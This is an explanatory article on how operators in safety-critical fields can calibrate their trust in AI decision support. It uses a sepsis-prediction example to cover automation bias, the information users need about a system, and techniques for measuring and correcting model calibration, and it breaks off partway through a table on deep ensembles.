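# Uncertainty and calibrated trust when AI advises people in safety-critical work

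## What does it mean to trust an AI adviser the right amount?

A decision support system is software that gives a person advice, a prediction or a warning and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators use such systems for decisions in which an error can injure or kill. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, safety depends on the judgement of the operator, the person who receives the advice and decides. An operator who follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong shows appropriate reliance. Engineers and psychologists took up the problem of how to achieve this decades ago for autopilots and automatic plant controllers, and AI researchers later adopted the question and much of its vocabulary.

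Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. Software that analyses his vital signs and blood results estimates an 80% probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends giving him antibiotics and an intensive care bed immediately. The doctor thinks influenza is more likely. She has a few minutes to decide, and another patient may need the last intensive care bed.

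If she accepts the recommendation and the man does not have sepsis, she has over-relied on it by accepting wrong advice, and someone else may go without the bed. Rejecting it when he does have sepsis is under-reliance, and he may die. If she has good reasons to doubt the recommendation but drops them because it is on the screen, that is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The term also covers cases where the absence of an alert leads an operator to miss something she would otherwise have seen.

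### Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and outcome

In this case, trustworthiness, trust, reliance and outcome are separate things, though everyday talk about "trusting AI" mixes them together. The software's trustworthiness is how often its advice is right for a given kind of patient in a given hospital. Trust is the doctor's attitude toward the software. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that connects research on trust between people to research on trust in machines, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is what the doctor does, which here means ordering the antibiotics or not. The outcome is what then happens to the patient.

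Lee and See define trust as an attitude so that they can ask whether it causes reliance. Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable, and those definitions already include part of what reliance means. Lee and See instead borrow a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. A doctor may trust the software's advice to admit a patient but have no bed to offer. She may also follow advice she distrusts because she has eleven other patients and an override requires a written justification. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system all affect reliance independently of trust, so a person's behaviour is poor evidence of her attitude.

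Outcomes are an even poorer measure of appropriate reliance. A patient can die after the doctor follows sound advice, or recover after the doctor ignores it. If the 80% is accurate, one in five such patients does not have sepsis, so some recommendations will be wrong even when the software and the doctor have both done as well as the information allowed. Appropriate reliance is therefore a standard for many cases over time, and a weak one for judging a single night. It also differs from trust calibration, which is the match between an operator's trust in a system and what the system can do, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers test for the two in largely the same way.

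### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When a navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and Lee and See report that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

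Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse, which can look like stubbornness, to false alarms. They attribute those false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. Suppose an alarm monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 10 have sepsis. It goes off for 9 of those 10, and also for 5% of everyone else, which makes about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are then real. A nurse who ignores every alarm will be right about 98% of the time, but will miss nine patients whose sepsis the alarm had detected. It would make little sense to tell her to trust the alarm more, because the fault lies in where the designer set the threshold.

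Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to the people who must work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse tends to produce both misuse and disuse.

### Lee and See's account of appropriate trust

If trust influences reliance, the remedy seems to be getting trust to the right level, which Lee and See show has several parts.

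*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short is called distrust and can lead to disuse. A high score on a trust questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether that trust is warranted unless we also know how capable the system is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much current research on this point.

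*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes one level of capability from another. If a software update takes the sepsis program from 95% right to 70% right and the doctor's confidence in it barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the program or a particular time. With high functional specificity, she trusts the program's advice on adults but doubts its advice on children. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when the blood results are six hours old and recovers when new ones arrive.

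Lee and See name three bases for trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A doctor who has seen forty good alerts from a program has evidence of its performance. But if she also knows that it relies heavily on blood pressure and that its makers designed it for surgical wards, she has grounds to doubt it for a dehydrated runner in the emergency department. Lee and See report that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with only one, which tends to be volatile.

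The source of the trust matters as well as its amount. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports that the automation literature counts trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who trusts an AI program because of its maker's name might trust it the right amount by luck, but her trust would not fall if the program got worse.

A trusting temperament is not necessarily dangerous. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a guess for others to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. Much of their framework is similarly untested. It organises a large body of findings,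 but many of these are about trust between people, and Lee and See found very little research on how personality, organisation and culture affect trust in machines.

### Why the right average is not enough

Resolution and specificity matter most in matching trust to an adviser's reliability, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. An operator who knows this accepts its advice 80 times, so their trust appears to match its accuracy perfectly. But with only two possible answers, rejecting right advice produces an error and rejecting wrong advice produces a correct decision, so the number of correct decisions depends on which 80 pieces of advice the operator accepts.

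| How the operator accepts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 times, only when the advice is right | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 80 times, at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| 80 times, including all the wrong advice | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Every time | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

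Three operators who each accept 80 of 100 recommendations end up with 100, 68 and 60 correct decisions, depending on which ones they accept. If *w* of the accepted recommendations are wrong, an operator makes 100 − 2*w* correct decisions. Accepting everything gives 80 correct decisions, so she does better than that only if *w* is below 10, which means catching more than half of the system's 20 errors. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad would do better to accept every recommendation.

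The operator who accepts 80 recommendations and gets 60 decisions right has a natural habit of accepting advice only when it agrees with what she already thought. When there are only two possible answers, her final decision is therefore always her first opinion, and she gets as many right as she would have alone. If the cases that mislead the software also mislead her, she accepts its mistakes and overrules it only when it could have corrected her.

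Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report for the US Department of Energy, relay the observation that the outputs of complex AI models often cannot be sorted into correct and incorrect, so users must work out in which respects an answer is sound. This makes it harder to tell sound advice from unsound advice, but trusting an adviser the right amount still depends on doing so. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, say the operator has to learn the system's error boundary, the line between inputs it handles correctly and inputs on which it fails. People can learn this through practice with simple tools. With images or long patient records, the boundary is not obvious, and a soldier or a locum doctor may have to rely on a system the first time they use it. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the system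 should give users an estimate of its own uncertainty in each case.

### Calibrated models and calibrated people

Calibration can describe either a model's probabilities or an operator's trust in the model. Model calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% turn out true. Trust calibration concerns whether the operator trusts the model the right amount, and neither kind of calibration guarantees the other.

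Two well-calibrated programs could each be right in 80 cases out of 100 but differ in how they assign confidence. Program A might attach a confidence of 80% to every recommendation. Program B might attach 98% to half of its recommendations, of which 49 out of 50 are right, and 62% to the other half, of which 31 out of 50 are right. A's number doesn't help a doctor decide which cases to check. With B, 19 of the 20 errors are in the half marked 62%, so a doctor with time to check only fifty patients knows which fifty to check. She gains from this only if she acts on the number. If she follows every recommendation alike, she gets 80 right with either program.

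A person's trust in an AI adviser can be well calibrated even when the adviser's stated confidence is not. Suppose a program reports 95% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. A doctor who has worked with it for a year has learned to discount its claims, but a colleague who started on Monday has not and may trust it too much.

A single percentage also does not show where the uncertainty comes from, which can matter more than its size when a doctor decides what to do next. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the case itself. Two men may have the same temperature, pulse, blood pressure and blood count, though one has sepsis and the other has influenza. The model cannot distinguish them from those readings, and training it on another million patients with the same readings would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A woman who gave birth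 yesterday may have a high pulse and white-cell count for ordinary reasons, but a model trained on records without such patients has had no examples from which to learn this. Adding records of such patients to the training data would reduce the uncertainty.

Dreslin and Baweja note that in medical diagnosis the distinction is crucial for deciding whether to collect more data. For the two men, the doctor might order a test whose result the program does not use. For the new mother, the doctor has reason to disregard the 80% entirely, because the program derived it from patients unlike this one. A percentage shown alone does not indicate which kind of uncertainty it reflects, though everyday wording sometimes does. According to Tomsett and colleagues, people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty and "chance" and "probability" for aleatoric uncertainty.

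Even an honest uncertainty estimate leaves some errors for the operator to find. Tomsett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario, which they call somewhat contrived, in which an analyst uses an image classifier to identify enemy vehicles. One vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training data, so the classifier's epistemic uncertainty is high and the analyst knows not to rely on its answer. Another has a familiar pattern, and the classifier misidentifies it because it has learned to tell vehicles apart by their camouflage. The analyst catches this error only because an explanation highlights the camouflage and she knows that the enemy paints different vehicles alike.

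### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with examples from flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) worries that operators may lose such knowledge. She argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection and often the difficult ones.

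Meanwhile the skill for those tasks fades. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may have become a novice again, yet will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. The operator will also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge feared that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have.

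Monitoring is no easier than taking over. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. Bainbridge also saw a logical problem. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, it is unclear how a human can decide whether to accept the computer's answer. She called this an impossible task, since the operator can at best judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

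Bainbridge's argument was mainly about machinery that acts, and it applies only partly to advice. The emergency doctor still examines every patient and can notice things that never reach the software, so she is in a better position than someone who watches dials. But Bainbridge did briefly consider advice, and she warned that people who follow it react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

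For plants, she proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't possible, practise on simulators. The automated systems that work best, and so rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training.

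## What do users want to know before they rely on an AI?

Operators can maintain their own skills through regular practice, but someone has to tell them what a new decision support system was built for and where it goes wrong. A doctor who first encounters a sepsis program on her first shift, for example, needs this information. Researchers have collected the questions that people in her position ask and found that developers often can't answer them.

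### Where the questions come from

To learn what users want to know about AI, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM rather than users themselves. The practitioners' job includes finding out what a product's users need. Before the interviews, the researchers surveyed the kinds of explanation that algorithms could already produce and wrote down the questions each kind could answer. The resulting "question bank" has nine categories. Six concern the model's reasoning: how it works overall, why it gave this answer, why it didn't give another, what it would answer if the case were different, what would have to change to get another answer, and how much could change without altering the answer. The other three concern its training data, output and performance.

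Most of the designers picked an AI product they knew well, listed the questions its users asked, and then went through the categories on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank already covered 124 of them. Some of the rest applied to only one product, and others became new entries, such as how the system changes over time and what other people have experienced with it. All 20 designers worked for one company and reported their users' questions secondhand.

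For *Hello AI* (2019), a team at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what the team called the system's "subjective point-of-view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, since a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

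Other studies are similarly small or less direct. For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about how to introduce an AI system to people without technical training. A sample this small can show that a question exists, but not how common it is. In shipping, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) concludes from 100 published studies, not from questioning operators, that someone supervising an autonomous ship from shore needs to know at all times what the system is doing.

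The IBM designers and the Google pathologists both wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular use, although they seem to disagree about accuracy. The designers repeatedly ranked performance as the least important category, especially for users without an AI background and for less critical decisions, while the pathologists asked about strengths and limitations. The designers objected mainly to accuracy figures. They thought that lay users would find the figures hard to interpret, that the figures might not match what users experienced, and that users would have to check the output anyway. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Google team later ran into the same difficulty. Standard accuracy measures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the system, partly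 because they did not know how often they themselves were wrong on the same kinds of case.

Users' questions also change over time. According to one IBM designer, users ask about data and output early on, while in everyday use they mostly ask why the system has just given an unexpected answer.

### What could answer them, and who has the answers

The evidence on what information developers supply is limited. It comes mainly from IBM's products around 2020 and Google's prostate cancer project, and newer products may do better.

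| Question | What could answer it | What developers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it, and on cases like mine? | Error rates for each type of case | Google's team had overall figures, but at first none for difficult tissue types |
| Where does it fail? | Results on known hard cases and a record of odd errors | Google's engineers each knew of some errors, but nobody tracked them all |
| What data was it built on? | The data's size, source and gaps, and who labelled it | 68.8% of the IBM products described their data or algorithm |
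| Why this answer? | The inputs that influenced it most, and what ruled out the expected answer | 37.5% of the IBM products explained individual decisions |
| How sure is it now? | A confidence score that someone has checked against outcomes | IBM's designers repeatedly dismissed such scores as little help to users |
| What would change its answer? | Running the model again with altered inputs | Uncommon in commercial products, according to Liao and colleagues |
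| Who answers for an error? | Laws, contracts and the employer's rules | Outside what a developer can learn by testing a model |

Establishing accuracy "on cases like mine" takes a lot of work, as the prostate cancer project found. Pathologists wanted to know how the model did on slides they found hard themselves, for instance where the tissue was crushed. The team could not tell them, because the experts who labelled the slides had recorded only the grade of the cancer. More labelling would take a lot of specialists' time, and the team put it off until the model had stopped improving and they needed to find its errors for their own purposes.

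The model sometimes made errors that no person would make, such as drawing a line through a single gland and marking one half as cancerous and the other as healthy. Cai and colleagues found that a warning about such errors was best given with a concrete example and an explanation that the model matches visual patterns and has no biological knowledge. The wording of a question mattered too. When they asked an engineer on another project what inputs a model used, the engineer wrote "images and metadata". They got a more useful answer by asking what the model does *not* use that a doctor would normally consider, which included how the disease had progressed over time.

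The IBM designers often ranked "Why this answer?" at the top. People tend to ask it when an answer surprises them, and they want to know why the system did not give the one they expected. For a stock-management tool that one designer worked on, a standard explanation method could show that a garment would not sell because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold. What a user does next can also depend on the answer to a "why" question. A manager can do nothing about a delivery that will be late because of a storm, but a phone call may fix a delay with a minor cause.

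The designers mentioned only three user questions about what would change an answer. Liao and colleagues think demand might grow once people know that such explanations exist. The emergency doctor could, for example, see whether the sepsis program's 80% falls when she enters a new blood pressure reading, though this would not show how the patient would respond to treatment. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues later turned the question bank into a design procedure that matches users' questions to explanation techniques. They tried it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

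Neither the bank's nine categories nor the pathologists' requests include responsibility for errors. That may be because the interviewers were asking about the AI, whereas responsibility depends on the institution that uses it. Zhang and colleagues note that accountability becomes difficult when operators are responsible for an automated decision they cannot explain.

### What a confidence score leaves out

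Many systems give only a confidence score, which addresses one of users' questions: how sure the system is now. One IBM designer reported that users who see such a score struggle to understand "does it mean it's going to do what I want it to do".

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead an operator about some kinds of cases. Suppose the sepsis program gives 100 patients a probability of 80%, and 80 of them do have sepsis. Ten of the 100 are women who have just given birth, and only 4 of those ten have sepsis. The score is right for the whole group, but the true rate is 40% for the new mothers and 84% (76 of 90) for the other patients. A doctor treating a new mother sees 80% and cannot tell that it is double the true rate for new mothers. She would need to see the program's results for new mothers, or at least know that its training records contained few of them.

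She also cannot tell from the score which reading produced it or who decided which past patients had sepsis. The pathologists cared about who made such judgements. Some said they had more confidence in Google's system because they knew its developers had tested it against the judgement of specialists in urological cancers, not general pathologists.

### Does telling people about limits and strengths help?

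Experiments so far give limited support for telling operators where a system is strong and where it is weak, though doing so seems sensible.

The most encouraging result comes from the prostate cancer project, although its design is weak. The team compared the model's errors with those of general pathologists and found that the model was clearly better in one respect. Pathologists tended to grade some group 1 cancers as group 2, which is more severe. The training materials therefore advised anyone unsure between the two grades to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was group 1. Over eight weeks, 20 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the AI. Of the 17 who answered questions afterwards, nine mentioned this advice. With the AI's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference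 that could easily be chance.

Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing who had remembered the advice, and they say it cannot establish cause. The pathologists who remembered it may have paid more attention to the AI throughout. Still, despite a weekly summary, nearly half of the 17 did not mention the part of the training that others called most useful.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran a more controlled test on a task with no danger in it. They had 272 American adults judge whether a person in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year. Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right in 80% of the cases:

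| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction with the model's confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Prediction with the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

For the last group, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong, and used it to group similar cases. A participant might learn that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% for people like this one.

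Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the researchers collected the solo group's data in a separate batch, which weakens the comparison. The gains are also small. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%, and the best group made only one more correct decision in every 40.

The eight wrong predictions among the 40 help to explain why. The researchers chose them so that the extra information gave a fair warning in four and false reassurance in the other four. When the warning was fair, people had 39% lower odds of following a wrong prediction if they saw a confidence score, and 45% lower odds if they saw accuracy for similar people, than if they saw only the prediction. When the reassurance was false, their odds were 2.8 times as high with a confidence score and 1.9 times as high with accuracy for similar people. Participants relied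 on the extra information in both cases, so it helped them only when it was accurate. Behzad and colleagues suggest that information about strengths and weaknesses calibrated trust slightly better than plain confidence did, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a test closer to medicine, in which 418 members of the British public each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment showed the image with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the regions that had influenced the model. The researchers varied only the introduction, using five groups. One group saw no examples. Three groups saw two examples each, with the AI confident in both, in neither, or in just one. The fifth group saw one confident and one unconfident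 example and also learned of a serious weakness in the AI, that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change its answer.

People who had learned about the weakness trusted the assessments more than those who had seen no examples (about 73 versus 67 on a scale of 0 to 100). Most of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences such as people's general readiness to trust AI. Frankness about the weakness may have reassured people, or they may have responded to having more information of any kind. The researchers could not separate these explanations with this study design. Showing the AI at its most confident rather than its least confident made no detectable difference.

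Whether greater trust was also better calibrated depended on how the AI's performance was measured. The researchers compared people's trust with six measures of that performance, and the two groups differed significantly on three of them. They did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, which of five sets of cases a person received accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of that contrast may come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates their trust at 70 for every prediction will look well calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time, even if they noticed no difference between the sets. In the trust ratings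 themselves, the set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5%. Participants made no diagnoses of their own, so the study measured what they thought of the AI and not whether they would have followed it.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

If each developer decides separately what to tell users, much will be left out. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), mostly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, propose a standard form. An expert scores an AI system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how well its performance is known, how well its bias and robustness are known, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Level 1 means roughly that nobody has addressed the dimension, and level 4 means that the assessment is comprehensive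 and takes the user into account. The scores apply to one task, so a system needs new scores for each use.

The first example is ChatGPT, running GPT-4, used to help an analyst check reports against nuclear non-proliferation agreements. It scores 3 for usability, 1 for transparency and 2 for everything else. Its performance score is only 2 because its public test results covered general science, not nuclear science, and because it gave the analyst no measure of uncertainty. The second example is a set of PhaseNet models, which detect earthquake waves in sensor recordings. They score 3 for performance because their developers had tested them on the right kind of data and estimated the uncertainty in the results. They score 2 for transparency and 1 for everything else.

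The form covers several of users' questions. For instance, to reach level 3 on bias and robustness, a developer must tell users under what conditions they should not use the system. But the criteria do not cover who is responsible for an error, and scores for a whole system cannot help a doctor decide about a particular patient.

The scores are also easy to misread. A high score for performance means that the developer knows how well the system performs, so a mediocre system can earn one. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. PhaseNet's developers had measured some bias but not robustness, so it scores 1 for bias and robustness. An operator who saw only that score would think they had measured neither.

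Steinmetz and colleagues scored both examples themselves. They call the model "tremendously useful" for discussions between developers and users, but do not report testing whether seeing the scores helps people trust a system more appropriately. To reach level 4 for performance, a developer must measure how well users do their own task with the system, and the scores need the same kind of test.

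## How does a model estimate its own uncertainty?

The doctor can judge the sepsis program's uncertainty about her patient only from the 80% on her screen. If the program is a neural network, a model that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights, the 80% comes from a short calculation that produces a percentage whether or not it is accurate.

### From scores to percentages

Suppose the program chooses between sepsis, influenza and dehydration. The network gives each diagnosis a score, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that they add up to 100%.

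| Diagnosis | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Softmax | Softmax if every score were doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 3.0 | 20.1 | 80% | 95% |
| Influenza | 1.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 5% |
| Dehydration | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.1% |

Doubling the scores leaves the diagnoses in the same order but raises the confidence in sepsis from 80% to 95%. Softmax does not ensure that either figure matches how often the diagnosis is correct. The confidence depends on how large the scores became during training, and training tends to inflate them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. During one stage of training, the error rate of one of the paper's image classifiers on new images fell from 29% to 27% while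 its probabilities became less accurate.

The percentages also have to add up to 100% across the answers on the list. If the man has heatstroke, which isn't on the list, softmax still divides the full 100% among sepsis, influenza and dehydration. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites earlier work showing that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high on inputs unlike the training data.

### Checking the percentages against outcomes

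Whether the percentages are accurate is something only outcomes can show. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1,

where *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* is the true answer and *P̂* is the model's confidence. In words, of all the answers to which the model gives a confidence of *p*, a share *p* are right. No finite set of cases can test this at every value of *p*. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

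ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|.

The same sum works for the probability of a single outcome. Suppose the sepsis program assesses 1,000 emergency patients, and the hospital later finds out which of them had sepsis.

| Average stated probability of sepsis | Patients | Had sepsis | Observed share | Gap (points) | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
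| 3% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 7 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 6.2 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.062. The ECE depends partly on where the researcher sets the bins. If she merges the bottom three rows into one, the average stated probability and the observed share in the merged bin are both 45%. The errors at 20% and 90% cancel out, and the ECE falls to 0.042 although no prediction has changed. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap in any bin, which here is 10 percentage points.

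A model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Of the 1,000 patients, 240 had sepsis, so a program that gave every patient a 24% probability, whatever their readings, would have an ECE of zero on this group. But it wouldn't help the doctor decide whom to treat first. The flawed program in the table is far more useful, because sepsis is eight times as common among the patients it puts at 90% as among those it puts at 3%.

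The program that gives everyone 24% lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the condition than to people who don't. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The 24% program scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the program in the table scores 0.78. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis), so lower is better. If everyone in a row of the table received that row's average probability, the table's program would score 0.137, compared with 0.182 for the 24% program.

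### When a wrong percentage leads to a wrong decision

How much a calibration error matters depends on what the doctor does with the model's estimate. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does 20 times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it, and let *p* be the true probability that the patient has sepsis. If one unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, treating the patient has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and not treating has an expected harm of 20*p*. Treatment is the better choice when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%).

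The program gives 600 of the patients a 3% probability of sepsis, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so a doctor who follows it sends them home. But 10% of them have sepsis. Sending all 600 home means 60 missed cases and 60 × 20 = 1,200 units of harm, while treating them all would mean 540 unnecessary treatments and 540 units. The program's error more than doubles the harm. The gap is larger at the other end of the table, 90% against 80%, but it doesn't affect this decision because both figures are far above the threshold.

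ECE weights a gap by the number of patients and ignores whether the gap crosses a threshold. A hospital choosing between two programs should therefore check their calibration around the probability at which its doctors would act. That probability changes with circumstances. If a false alarm would deprive another patient of the last intensive care bed, a miss might be only four times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for giving the man the bed would rise to 1/5, or 20%.

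### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction leaves the network unchanged and divides every score by a single number, the temperature *T*, before softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the percentages less extreme, so *T* = 2 would lower the man's 80% to 61%. A temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer takes a set of cases with known answers that the network did not train on, and chooses the temperature that makes those answers most probable overall. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second on most hardware. The diagnosis with the highest score stays the same, so the program's accuracy does not change.

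For the 1,000 patients above, the best temperature is about 1.55. It changes the stated 3% to 10%, the 20% to 29% and the 90% to 80%, and leaves the 50% unchanged. The ECE drops from 0.062 to 0.011, and the doctor now treats the 600 patients she would have sent home. A fair test would need new patients, because these patients determined the temperature.

Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested were overconfident and that temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence with a single number, corrected this surprisingly well. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Their paper made overconfidence the standard description of neural networks, but it no longer fits all of them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers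 with three older ones and found that the recent ones tended to be *under*confident on images like those they had trained on. One of the recent models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older model, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%.

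Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable, but this depends on the decision. Suppose doctors treat patients whose probability of sepsis is above 4.8%. If a program gave healthy-looking patients a 10% probability when the true rate was 2%, doctors would treat all of them, though 98 in 100 would not need it. A hospital also could not predict a model's calibration from its age. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

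Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every case. If a woman who gave birth yesterday and a man with influenza have the same scores, their percentages will match both before and after scaling, even if the training records contained thousands of men like him and no women like her. The method therefore adds no information about epistemic uncertainty. Hekler and colleagues found that it can also make calibration worse when new images differ severely from the training data.

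### Comparing several networks

To estimate what a network has not learned, developers compare several networks that fit the training records about equally well. The networks should give similar answers for a patient who resembles many others in the records. When few records resemble the patient, training does not force the answers to match, so differences between them are a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

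A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from the differences between several networks' predictions. The developer trains the networks separately, usually about five, starting each from different random weights. Every network assesses the patient, and the program reports the average of their probabilities and measures how far they differ.

One way to measure the difference is with entropy, which describes how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 bits when one answer has 100% and 1 bit when each has 50%. The entropy of the networks' average prediction represents the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' individual entropies represents the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that remains within each network. The rest of the total represents the epistemic part. In the table, five networks assess three patients, and the average probability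 of sepsis is 50% for each patient.

| Patient | The five probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with ambiguous signs | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Woman who has just given birth | 10%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 90% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
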